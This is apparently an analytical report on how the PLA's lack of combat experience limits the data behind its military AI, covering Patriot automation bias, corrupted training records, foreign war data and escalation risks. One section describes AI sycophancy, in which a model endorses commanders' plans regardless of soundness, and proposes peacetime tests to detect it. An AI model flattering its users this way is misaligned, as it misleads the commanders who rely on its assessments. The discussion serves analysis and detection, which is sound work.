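The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, among aircraft of many kinds, and early studies suggested that the automatic mode would handle ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to control each step. After the war, the Army was very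 pleased with Patriot and expected crews to trust it without question. It also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but could not persuade the system's developers and trainers to be more cautious.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing two British airmen and an American, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

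Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anything fired, but the system stayed in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the order was enough to make a launcher fire. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

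The US Army's combat data on Patriot made its trust in the system less accurate, because success against Scuds showed little about whether Patriot could tell a missile from a friendly jet. How far a crew should believe an alarm also depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. Suppose a system detects every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 50 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it raises about 51 alarms, of which one is false. With 10 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, it raises about 30 alarms, of which 20 are false. A crew that learned to trust the system in the first situation would be wrong to trust it in the second, even though the system is the same.

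Hawley thinks the individual crews, who were not especially gullible, did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training for its rote drills. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* also blames automation bias, but notes how hard it is for people to watch an automated system and override it when it errs. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied the PLA's procurement requests, compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, another air defence system, and attributes crews' bias to training, processes and policies.

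A crew can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. If Ding is right, operators with better-calibrated trust would have prevented only some of the harm.

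After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that crews still make the same kinds of mistake in tests when events depart from the script. The PLA's scripted exercises could create the same problem without a war, because crews learn to trust a system that always succeeds in them but may be unreliable elsewhere, and they get no practice at noticing when it fails.

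### AI that agrees with its commander

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned the force about AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" and blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, training rewards agreement, even with blatant errors. PLA Daily feared that such a model would distort its assessments and ignore alternatives to endorse choices commanders had already made, trapping them in "information cocoons". This would make tactical and strategic miscalculation more likely.

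Flattery is dangerous because agreement normally counts as evidence that a plan is sound, and a flatterer's endorsement looks the same to a commander as an honest adviser's. If half of a commander's plans are sound, and an honest adviser endorses 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, an endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. An endorsement from a flatterer that approves 95 per cent of the sound plans and 90 per cent of the unsound ones raises it only to about 51 per cent.

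Officers can tell an honest adviser from a flatterer by showing it plans known to be bad. An honest adviser would endorse three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³), while a flatterer would do so about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Officers who have fought remember a few such plans. A veteran of Cao Bang could describe the original plan of attack, with its eight-to-one advantage, and see whether the program endorsed it, provided its data did not include how the battle went.

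Officers who have never fought can judge an AI adviser only by how it performs in exercises. If the exercises are scripted so that their plans succeed, a sycophantic adviser will appear to have been right each time it endorsed one. Its flattery will also seem normal to officers whose subordinates already tell them what they want to hear.

The PLA can nevertheless test programs for sycophancy in peacetime. Testers could have two officers describe the same situation, each favouring a different plan, and see whether the program agreed with both. They could also insert a deliberate error, such as too little fuel for the distance, and see whether the program objected less when the commander seemed committed to the plan. A program could pass both tests and still give bad advice.

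### Applying the evidence to PLA officers

None of these experiments compares people who have fought with people who have not, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of combat experience. The most direct test would be to give officers from one army the same training and task, then compare the results of those with and without combat experience. Kahn and colleagues want to see similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers, which could include this comparison.

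The findings probably apply best to junior PLA operators doing quick tasks with a definite answer, such as classifying radar tracks. Poor skill and a little knowledge of AI would probably lead these operators to trust the machine too much, though good training could correct much of this. The findings apply less well to a theatre commander choosing a campaign plan, who has more time, a plan of his own and no known right answer to check it against. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that, unless the machine's advice flatters him, such a commander might trust it too little.

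Participants in these experiments also lost nothing by being wrong. In the PLA, one mistake can end a career. An officer whose attack fails has an excuse if he followed a program his superiors endorsed, but not if he overruled it, so he might follow advice he distrusts. Leaders who turned to AI because they doubted their officers' judgement would be unlikely to encourage those officers to overrule it.

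Official PLA writing, by contrast, stresses human control. Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018, and 153 in 2025, that explicitly left the final decision or the responsibility for it with a human commander. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew almost as fast, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the emphasis has strengthened only a little. Lim cautions that the articles show what the institution endorses and cannot show what officers believe. Commanders with formal authority over a machine also may not use it. Patriot's operators had the authority to stop an engagement, but Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

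## Exercises and other countries' wars as sources of data

The PLA can gather some of the data it lacks without going to war, by recording its own exercises and studying other countries' wars. How much this helps AI depends on the form and amount of the data. An observer's report on why an attack failed is a useful lesson for officers, but a program can't learn to recognise a drone from it. The results of a few missile firings can correct a number in a simulator, but training a program usually takes many machine-readable records, such as labelled images or radar tracks.

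### Training bases and blue forces

The PLA's ground force has about 14 large training bases, according to *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army intelligence paper. At the best known, Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, visiting units fight a resident blue force organised like an American combined arms brigade. The base has a mock-up of Taiwan's Presidential Office Building. Sanjie, a base of the theatre command that faces Taiwan, has an urban training area of 0.8 square kilometres, with several buildings of more than six storeys. The urban area at the US Army's equivalent base in California covers 0.5 square kilometres.

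The PLA has had blue forces of some kind since 1975, but it formed new dedicated units in 2014 and has used them much more since. The Rocket Force set up a blue force battalion in 2004 and enlarged it to a regiment in 2018. It also has a unit that creates difficult electromagnetic conditions for the others. The navy only recently began to set up a formal blue force.

During an exercise, the PLA can record where every vehicle went, when a radar picked up an aircraft, how long a staff took to issue an order and how often a message failed to arrive. A program can learn from such records how PLA units really move and decide, and engineers can use them to correct a simulator's assumptions about speed, fuel and delay. The records are a much less reliable source on the enemy. The blue force at Zhurihe consists of Chinese soldiers acting on the PLA's understanding of how Americans fight. A program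 trained on its battles would learn to beat that imitation, with whatever mistakes it contains.

The PLA Air Force is moving from scripted scenarios to free air combat, in which pilots choose their own tactics against aircraft unlike theirs. This produces better data as well as better pilots, because a hundred flights of one script are close to one example repeated a hundred times and don't show what would have happened if a pilot had acted differently. Chinese pilots have also flown against the air forces of Pakistan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, which don't share the PLA's habits.

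Operations close to Taiwan and Japan bring the PLA nearer to its likely opponents. Some of its exercises around Taiwan have included more than 150 aircraft. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #24* (2026) reports that the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* finished 40 days of training in the South China Sea and the western Pacific in June 2026, probably its longest deployment, and that Japanese forces shadowed it for part of the way. The Chinese ships could record how real Japanese radars, ships and aircraft behave, which no training base can reproduce. But militaries keep some radar settings and jamming techniques for wartime so that opponents can't record them beforehand.

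Records of several services working together are probably the scarcest. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025), part of a monthly survey of the services' online publications, found very few articles on joint training and took this as a sign that the PLA does little of it. Editors may prefer stories about their own service, but an article in PLA Daily also suggests that joint training is limited. It describes air and naval units in the south advancing from training with one type of aircraft to mixing types, and then to combining ships and aircraft. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026) comments that many of these scenarios would seem rudimentary to American forces.

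The US Army paper is more positive and credits a decade of reforms with major improvements in joint operations. Both judgements can be right if the PLA started from a low level. The PLA is also still building its training system. Exovera (2025) describes an October 2024 meeting, led by Zhang Youxia, on a new model of combined arms training. The Party has since expelled Zhang.

### Virtual and real fighters in one battle

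In the air force training that Liang described in August 2026, pilots on the ground fly virtual fighters in the same battle as pilots in real aircraft. The military commentator Zhang Junshe told Liang that flight data from both could help AI pilots develop from "rule-driven to data-driven models". Engineers specify what a rule-driven model does in each situation, while a data-driven model learns from records of what pilots did, for example by predicting a pilot's next move from the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft. Zhang also suggested adding virtual aircraft flown by AI to the exercises, which would pit the program against human opponents trying to beat it.

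When real and virtual aircraft fight in the same exercise, flight data from a real J-16 can show where the simulator's model of the aircraft is wrong, but data from a virtual J-16 can reveal only how the pilot behaved, because the simulator determines how the aircraft flies. Pilots don't fire live missiles at each other in exercises, so even when both aircraft are real, a computer's missile model determines the hits and misses.

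Mixing the two sorts of data creates another risk. If the air force stored results from real and virtual aircraft in one archive without marking which were which, engineers who later used the archive to check the simulator would partly be comparing the simulator with its own output, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Labelling the data from the start prevents this.

The navy is also trying to learn more from its exercises. Wong's *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions* reports that a new unit quickly analysed thousands of "combat data points" from one exercise and compiled them into a report for the ships. Although nobody was fighting, such data could still show a captain that his crew was slow to pass on a radar contact. Takshashila Institution's *Train For A Fight* summarises an article by an instructor at the Dalian Naval Academy,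 who likewise wants training to use simulation, networks and big data to approximate future combat.

The PLA records much of what it learns from exercises in written reviews. War on the Rocks reports that after every major training event, units in all the services review what went well and badly, and the results go up the chain of command to the CMC. Language models can now search and summarise decades of these reviews much faster than staff could, but if officers leave problems out of the reviews, the summaries will lack them too.

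### False scores

The PLA has been trying for years to stop officers from faking their training. Discipline inspectors sent by the CMC began watching drills in November 2017 and covered all five theatre commands, as Chan reported in 2018. A 2019 regulation, the first of its kind, set criteria for identifying malpractice in training. An officer from the CMC's training department said it was meant to correct cheating, waste and bureaucracy, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military tackles combat readiness with new regulation*.

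The complaints continued in March 2024, when General He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese general calls for crackdown on ‘fake combat capabilities’ in the military* thought he meant faulty equipment, deceptive training or both. PLA Daily had reported on "night exercises" that units held around sunset. In February 2026, according to The Star's *Make every penny count for combat, China’s military told* (2026), PLA Daily was again attacking "formalism in training", or going through the motions. In November 2026 Jones and colleagues still counted false certificates and maintenance records among the PLA's problems.

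Eight years of complaints show that cheating in exercises has persisted, but not how common it is. More inspections can uncover more cheating even as cheating declines. Inspectors may also catch an invented score more easily than a real drill whose log overstates how hard the conditions were.

The sunset drills show how such records could mislead a program. Suppose gunners hit 80 per cent of their targets at sunset and 50 per cent in full darkness, and six out of ten drills logged as night drills took place at sunset. The logged hit rate will be 68 per cent (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50), and a program trained on the log will predict that rate for a night attack.

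The usual test would not expose the error. Developers hold back some of the records, train the program on the rest and check how well it predicts those held back. Here the held-back records come from the same log, so they also show about 68 per cent, and the forecast looks excellent. A program that correctly forecast 50 per cent would appear to be 18 points off, so developers choosing between the two would pick the worse one.

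Honest mistakes do less harm than inflated scores because they go in both directions. If half of all shots hit and careless clerks swap hits and misses in one result in ten at random, the log will still show a hit rate of about 50 per cent. When officers inflate their scores, the errors all raise the recorded rate.

Small exaggerations also compound when a plan depends on several units. Suppose an attack needs three units to be ready, and each has a reported 95 per cent chance of being ready but a true chance of 80 per cent. If the units are independent, planning software will calculate an 86 per cent chance that all three are ready (0.95³), when the real chance is 51 per cent (0.8³).

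Automatic recording would make cheating harder. A program could compare the time stamp on every "night" drill with the time of sunset, or a vehicle's maintenance log with the hours on its engine. These checks could find many invented results, though an officer who knew about them could try to falsify the time stamps too. At a meeting in 2024, one PLA delegate suggested using big data against corruption in the force.

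Accurate records can still leave out whatever is hard to score. In 2026, PLA Daily described an air force brigade whose Party committee members asked why its training was old-fashioned. The head of the training section admitted that he had left new courses out of the daily plan because their results were slow to appear and hard to quantify. An AI trained on that brigade's records would learn mostly from the old courses. Asia Society takes the article as a sign that the PLA's training falls short of its own standards, although PLA Daily published it partly to show Party committees correcting such problems.

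The units in the south now judge pilots by "system contribution rate", which is how much they help the whole force, instead of by their own victories. In one exercise, a pilot who was ready to fire broke off because an early shot would have exposed the plan before friendly forces were in position. This would have counted against him under the old scoring. The new measure is closer to what matters in war, but it is harder to check. Analysts can rerun a simulated battle without that pilot and see what changes, but in a real exercise somebody has to estimate his contribution and may have a reason to be generous.

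### What China learns from Russia

A former Western intelligence official told Banco, Landay and Martina of Reuters in April 2025 that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines in the war in Ukraine, with Beijing's approval, to draw tactical lessons. The claim is plausible, but it rests on one unnamed person. US officials said that the Chinese citizens fighting for Russia, by contrast, were mercenaries with no apparent direct link to their government. According to the Kyiv Independent, the officials also thought these fighters were poorly trained, so the PLA is unlikely to have learned much from them.

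The evidence for training exchanges is better because Reuters saw some of the documents. Its report, published by the Taipei Times (2026), describes an agreement that Russian and Chinese officers signed in Beijing on 2 July 2025. About 200 Russian soldiers were to train at Chinese bases, and hundreds of Chinese troops in Russia. European intelligence agencies said that about 200 Russians did train in China late that year, mostly in using drones, and that some later fought in Ukraine. Chinese troops had been training in Russia since at least 2024.

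CFR (2025) relays an unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source's claim that Russia planned to train about 600 Chinese personnel in 2025, partly in how to counter Western weapons. Ukraine has an interest in portraying China as a participant in the war, but the number fits the "hundreds" in the agreement. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese troops also took tanks and unmanned equipment to Russia's Center-2026 exercise, where drone swarms found targets for ground units, according to Li's *Chinese PLA completes Russia’s Center-2026 exercise with 99A tanks, unmanned systems* (2026).

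At a PLA centre in Yibin, Russian soldiers learned to fly drones partly on flight simulators. If they later told their instructors which simulated skills had worked at the front, the PLA would have a rare check on its simulators from a real war. Many of the trainees were themselves instructors and would be well placed to make the comparison.

Chinese companies may be getting feedback on equipment in a similar way. Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone and found a Chinese minicomputer, motors and servos inside. Reuters reported that experts from private Chinese firms had worked on drones for a Russian manufacturer. If a customer complains that a part fails in the cold, the supplier learns something useful, even if that information never reaches the PLA.

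These accounts describe people teaching people and companies supplying parts, but they do not show that Russia has given China large quantities of drone video, radar recordings or jamming logs. Russia may have done so secretly, and China has much to offer in return. Lee and Bondar trace the PLA's interest in the war through its training and procurement, but that interest is not evidence that the PLA has the data to train a targeting program.

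### Chinese weapons in the India-Pakistan fighting

In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defence systems in a short conflict with India. A US congressional commission said this was the first time such modern Chinese weapons had been used in active combat, according to The Star's *China leveraged India-Pakistan conflict to test military edge* (2025). Dawn reports that China supplies about 82 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports. The commission described the fighting as a "real-world field experiment" for Chinese arms.

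Pakistan's foreign minister told parliament that Pakistani fighters had shot down French-made Rafales, and that the Chinese were pleased. According to The Wire, China has since officially claimed a first combat success for the J-10CE, the export model, in a report that also included a prediction that this would help sales. Both governments had reasons to publicise a victory. For engineers, the useful information is in the details of each shot, such as the range, the target's manoeuvres and whether the missile's radar held its lock. According to The War Zone's *China's J-10C Fighter*, the combat is likely to give China very valuable data on its own equipment and on the Western equipment that India used.

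How much of this reached the PLA is uncertain. India says China gave Pakistan live information on Indian positions during the crisis. Pakistan denies this, and China has neither confirmed nor denied it. According to the Belfer Center, the package China now offers buyers includes information sharing and data networks. Such links could carry records back to China, and Pakistan could also hand over the records afterwards.

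Even complete Pakistani records would not be enough for an engineer to label each long-range missile shot as a hit or a miss. The side that fires knows when and how it fired, but the wreckage falls on the other side of the border. India knows which aircraft it lost but has only partial knowledge of the shots. Neither government is likely to share its information with the other.

The number of shots is also small. If Pakistan had fired ten missiles and five had hit, the true hit rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That would be enough to reject a simulator that used a hit rate of 95 per cent, but not to choose between simulators that used 40 and 70 per cent. Pakistan also used the PL-15E, an export version that may not perform like the PLA's own.

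India may have gained data as well. In *China's J-10 'Dragon' shows teeth in India-Pakistan combat debut* (2025), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, noted Indian media reports that an intact PL-15 missile had been recovered. If so, Indian engineers could study its radar and look for ways to jam it. The PLA's record of the missile's performance would then come from combat against an enemy that did not yet have that knowledge.

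Thailand and Cambodia, which fought along their border later in 2025, also own Chinese-made weapons. Thailand's include tanks, and Cambodia's include rocket launchers. Data from that fighting could help the manufacturers make these weapons more reliable, but the PLA would learn little from it about air and naval battles, for which it most needs evidence.

### Ukraine's archive

Ukraine has a large amount of the kind of data that the PLA lacks. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use it to train AI for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ritters' *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of combat drone footage and grows by more than five terabytes a day. In June an American company, Enabled Intelligence, separately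 offered half a million hours of Ukrainian footage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

The number of hours of video overstates how much a program can learn from it. Five minutes of video of one tank, at 25 frames a second, gives 7,500 pictures of the same tank in the same field. Labelled images are even scarcer than distinct ones. Fedorov spoke of millions of labelled images in The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. Two million hours of video at that frame rate would contain about 180 billion frames, so even ten million labelled images would be fewer than one frame in 10,000. Programs can also learn something from the unlabelled frames.

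The labelled part is still very valuable because it shows vehicles, drones and infantry in a real war, in smoke, under camouflage and half destroyed, through the cameras that drones carry. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that the programme is meant for models used in semi-autonomous weapons.

Foreign developers cannot take the data away. They send their training and validation code to a secure platform, which trains the model, a defence ministry official told United24 Media. Developers can also test the model on combat footage that was not used to train it, so the archive supplies both training data and test data, which Chinese experts say the PLA lacks. Ukraine also keeps control of who benefits. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage, which would be worth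 much less if anyone could copy it.

China could try to steal the archive. The US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and United24 Media acknowledges that the platform could be breached despite its security. But an archive that grows by terabytes every day is difficult to copy unnoticed, and a stolen copy would start to go out of date immediately.

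Developers could also use footage from a long war to measure how much accuracy a program loses as the enemy changes its camouflage, vehicles and tactics. They could train the program on footage from one year and test it on footage from the next. If it recognised 90 per cent of vehicles in the first year and 70 per cent in the second, an army would know that it had to retrain such programs often, and roughly how often. The PLA can measure how its programs cope with a blue force that changes its methods, but no exercise can provide the same measurement, because the blue force is not adapting to stay alive.

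### American operational data

The United States has used AI in operations as well as in tests. Its Central Command has acknowledged that computer-vision software helped it find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The 2026 campaign against Iran, which impressed PLA Daily, may have added to US records of AI use in combat.

An armed force that uses AI in a campaign can record what the program recommended, what the human analyst decided and what later evidence showed. This record can help officers judge how far to trust the program, for instance by showing whether analysts were usually right when they overruled it. The PLA can record recommendations and decisions in an exercise, but without a war it cannot check them against later evidence from combat.

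American records also have a gap, because people check some of a program's answers much more carefully than others. Suppose a program flags 100 objects as missile launchers, and aircraft strike them all and confirm that 90 were launchers. The program found nearly all the launchers if there were 100 in the area, but missed 210 if there were 300, and analysts can't tell which is true from the strike records alone. Intelligence from other sources may reveal some of the launchers the program missed, especially those that later fire.

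American operations also provide little evidence of how AI would perform against China. In a war with China, a program that had worked well against Iran's air defences would face a much larger number of modern systems, operated by people who had studied the earlier campaign.

### Whether data from Ukraine would help in a war over Taiwan

Footage helps most when it shows what the program will have to recognise. CEPA explains that a company building a system to intercept Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds, and that pictures of tanks or trenches are no use to it. A war over Taiwan would probably begin with missiles, aircraft and ships, and a Chinese landing force would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The fibre-optic drones common in Ukraine typically fly 10 to 20 kilometres. Video from them would be almost no help in training a program to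 find a submarine or defend a fleet.

Developers could learn more from footage of the war in Ukraine about the fighting after a landing, when small drones would hunt vehicles and soldiers among Taiwan's towns and hills. Ukrainian drones mostly film Russian equipment, while Russian drones film Ukrainian forces, who have American HIMARS rocket launchers and Abrams tanks. Taiwan has bought both, so Russia's archive would be more useful than Ukraine's to a Chinese program that has to recognise Taiwan's weapons. Ukraine's archive would help developers on Taiwan's side less, because it contains few of the vehicles that the PLA would bring ashore.

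Some knowledge from other countries' wars would carry over even if the images from those wars do not resemble the PLA's own theatre. Engineers who know how drone operators lose and recover a signal under jamming can build better simulators for any theatre. Records of how many drones reach their targets would give planners a realistic starting point in place of a manufacturer's figure. The PLA would still have to adjust those numbers for sea winds, longer distances, and Taiwanese and American jamming. It could test its own drones in sea winds and over longer distances in peacetime.

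## What analysts infer about Chinese decisions in a crisis or war

Outsiders cannot observe how China's leaders would use AI in a crisis, so analysts reason from evidence such as purges, purchases and official writing. They draw on much the same facts but disagree about whether untested AI makes China more or less likely to choose to go to war. They also make inferences about how AI might affect a crisis that neither side wants to become a war, and how much authority the PLA will give AI at all.

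### Overconfidence

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, published in 2025, argues that AI could convince Chinese leaders that they would win a war they would in fact lose:

1. The PLA has no modern combat experience, so it uses AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute.
2. Officers who fear the consequences of bad news filter what they tell Xi Jinping.
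3. AI systems that learn from the filtered reports repeat their omissions.
4. The systems' forecasts are too optimistic, and leaders believe them.
5. The leaders attack Taiwan with a false sense of superiority, much as Russia misjudged Ukraine.

The claim about filtering is plausible. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Thomas Christensen of Columbia University considers the possibility that Xi removed top generals for expressing realistic doubts about his goal of being ready for a Taiwan war by 2027. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to pass on only good news. The third step holds only for some systems. Lim points out that officers' exaggerations would carry over into software that uses readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records, but mostly not into software that learns mainly from sonar or satellite images.

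The least supported claim in the argument is that leaders believe the forecasts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute doesn't name any system the PLA has fielded or any decision a forecast influenced. Liu also reported that PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, which shows that at least some people in the PLA expect the problem and want to guard against it.

Filtered reports can already mislead a leader, and AI could make the problem worse by appearing to offer a second opinion. Suppose Xi thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a landing force is ready. His staff would call it ready 90 per cent of the time if it were and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, so a favourable report should raise his estimate to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). A program trained only on such reports will repeat their conclusion without adding any information. If he mistakes it for an independent source of the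 same quality, his estimate will rise to 69 per cent. With three such programs, it will reach 84 per cent.

Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, expects overconfidence to be most dangerous from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. By then, Wuthnow argues, Xi will have replaced purged officers with better-qualified ones who have less power to object if he becomes too optimistic about war. Christopher Nye, replying in War on the Rocks, thinks this prediction is probably wrong because Wuthnow overlooks the informal networks that the purges are destroying. Nye doubts that the new officers will be so capable but also expects Xi to receive less honest information, and neither argument depends on AI.

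### Restraint

The opposite inference is that leaders who know their forces, commanders and AI are unproven will doubt they can win and so avoid war. There is some evidence of such doubt. Axios' *CIA director* (2023) reports that in February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi and his military leaders, having watched Russia's war in Ukraine, probably had doubts about whether an invasion of Taiwan would succeed. His remarks are almost four years old, and he did not mention AI.

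The purges may be a sign that Xi does not expect to fight soon. Sudduth (2026) argues in *Double-Edged Swords* that leaders who anticipate a major war are unlikely to remove experienced commanders shortly before it. Saddam Hussein, for example, stopped purging and began promoting on merit once he saw that losing to Iran could remove him from power, and his army fought better in 1987 and 1988. China's leaders promoted more officers with combat experience after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But Sudduth also argues that purges make starting a war less risky for a leader personally, because they weaken the people who could punish him if it fails.

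The restraint argument is weakest when it infers that leaders who doubt the PLA's readiness will avoid war. Fravel (2025) points out in *Is China's Military Ready for War?* that Beijing has rarely waited for good conditions before fighting. Fravel's examples are Korea in 1950, when years of civil war had ruined the economy, India in 1962, soon after Mao had purged China's most senior officer, and Vietnam in 1979, when the PLA was ill-prepared. These cases show that unreadiness does not always prevent war, but not how often it does. Cases where Beijing held back because its army was unready are harder to identify because no war took place.

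Even if Xi doubts that an invasion would succeed, he has other options. Christensen thinks that a blockade of Taiwan would be relatively easy for China, and that Xi could call it off and present it as a successful punishment, which he could not do with a failed landing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Political Purification and Strategic Realignment in the PLA* suggests that the loss of senior officers also makes a long blockade less promising. The remaining leaders may therefore prefer missile strikes or a decapitation strike (an attack meant to eliminate Taiwan's leadership), so caution about an invasion could lead to a more sudden war.

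Bonny Lin, another contributor to the CSIS collection, looks for effects of the purges in the PLA's exercises. In 2024 the PLA launched large exercises within three or four days of Taiwanese actions it objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days to respond in April and 12 in December. Lin thinks missing commanders may have caused the delays but accepts that the reasons could be political. Four exercises are too few to show which explanation is right.

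Heath also doubts that the PLA is preparing for war, but his reason is that it exists mainly to keep the Party in power. If he is right, better-tested AI would do little to make China's leaders more willing to fight.

### Escalation

Another argument is that AI might lead to a war neither side intended. PLA commanders could rely on decision aids whose workings they cannot inspect, and if the aids misclassify an opponent's actions, China could respond to a threat that does not exist.

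Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for tools that would search the web, measure public sentiment and predict political events. If China's leaders came to depend on such tools, they warn, the United States would need new ways to send signals. For example, if Washington moved an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to show restraint, a program that had learned that navies move their carriers out of missile range before a strike could report the withdrawal as preparation for an attack. An experienced diplomat might make the same mistake, but colleagues could question the diplomat's reasoning.

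An opponent may also mislead the program deliberately. *China's AI Arsenal* describes how a military could flood social media with false signals or disrupt the companies that sell satellite images, and unintentionally cause an escalation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute still recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in open sources to confuse PLA models. This could be useful once a war had begun, but in a crisis it might produce the misreading that Probasco and colleagues fear, since the Americans could not be sure how false data would affect a program they had never seen.

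*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) adds three other routes to escalation. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide. It could also improve attacks on command networks, making each side feel it must use its weapons before it loses the ability to control them. Leaders might also send uncrewed aircraft or ships into situations too dangerous for a crew. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* found that many of the Chinese experts writing in a sample of more than 50 Chinese journal articles also feared that military AI could cause rapid, uncontrollable escalation.

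The escalation argument depends on leaders relying on AI decision aids, which is doubtful. A procurement request shows that a PLA unit wants a prediction, but a leader who receives it may still ask for other evidence. People also misread signals without AI, so the aids increase the risk only if they make more or faster mistakes than the staff they replace, or if leaders check less because of them. Serious crises are too rare for anyone to have measured these effects.

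### Limited use

If the PLA cannot show that AI works for large decisions, it may leave those decisions to people and use AI only for narrow tasks that it can test. AI would then contribute much less to overconfidence and escalation.

Stokes told a US congressional commission in February 2024 that the PLA would probably introduce AI into command in stages. It would first use AI for cyberattacks on enemy command networks, then to control drones, choose targets and help plan battles. Stokes expected Beijing to hesitate over AI for strategic or political decisions because the technology was immature and because Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so immaturity is now a weaker reason for caution, but the concern for political control remains as strong.

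Stokes notes that PLA commanders may distrust an AI system they cannot explain, while Chinese leaders may trust a programmable machine more than they trust people. Nouwens similarly suggests that leaders might use AI to guard against disloyal officers.

Analysts are most likely to err when they assume that the PLA's actual use of AI will follow official limits. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is actively adopting commercial language models. A unit can confine a target-recognition program to recognising targets, but a language model installed to summarise reports can also draft a plan or recommend a strike. A rule that a human must decide would not prevent a hurried commander from approving every recommendation.

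### Lim's study of PLA Daily

The largest body of evidence about limited use comes from Lim's study of August 2026. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or Party control. Of these, 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 explicitly affirmed the human commander's final authority over AI.

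Lim counted the articles by searching the full text for Chinese keywords and combinations of nearby phrases. An article qualified if it placed the final decision or the responsibility with a human, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand or with an automated classifier, so the count is easy to repeat. But it can include articles that mention human control only in passing, and it misses those that make the same point in unexpected words. It would also rise if a phrase such as "human-in-the-loop" became fashionable, even if opinions stayed the same. Lim therefore presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language.

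PLA Daily's AI coverage grew from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the share affirming human authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. At the 2018 rate, about 117 articles would have affirmed human authority in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in such articles came from the paper writing more about AI in general. The figures are good evidence that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the principle of human command, but much weaker evidence that the PLA has become more worried about losing human command.

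The newspaper gives mostly professional reasons, arguing that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. It uses such operational language more than 20 times as often as language about Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, since in the PLA an argument about a commander's duties can also serve a political purpose.

Lim also found about 340 PLA Daily articles that connected AI with training data or data quality, and the annual number rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some warn that narrow training sets produce programs with "high score, low ability". The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article warning that officers frightened by purges might file false reports that military AI would then learn from. Either nobody is allowed to print such a warning, because it would blame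 Xi's own campaign, or the PLA has not recognised the problem. Lim thinks open sources cannot settle which is true, but argues that the silence is harmful either way, because it keeps the PLA from openly debating the problem.

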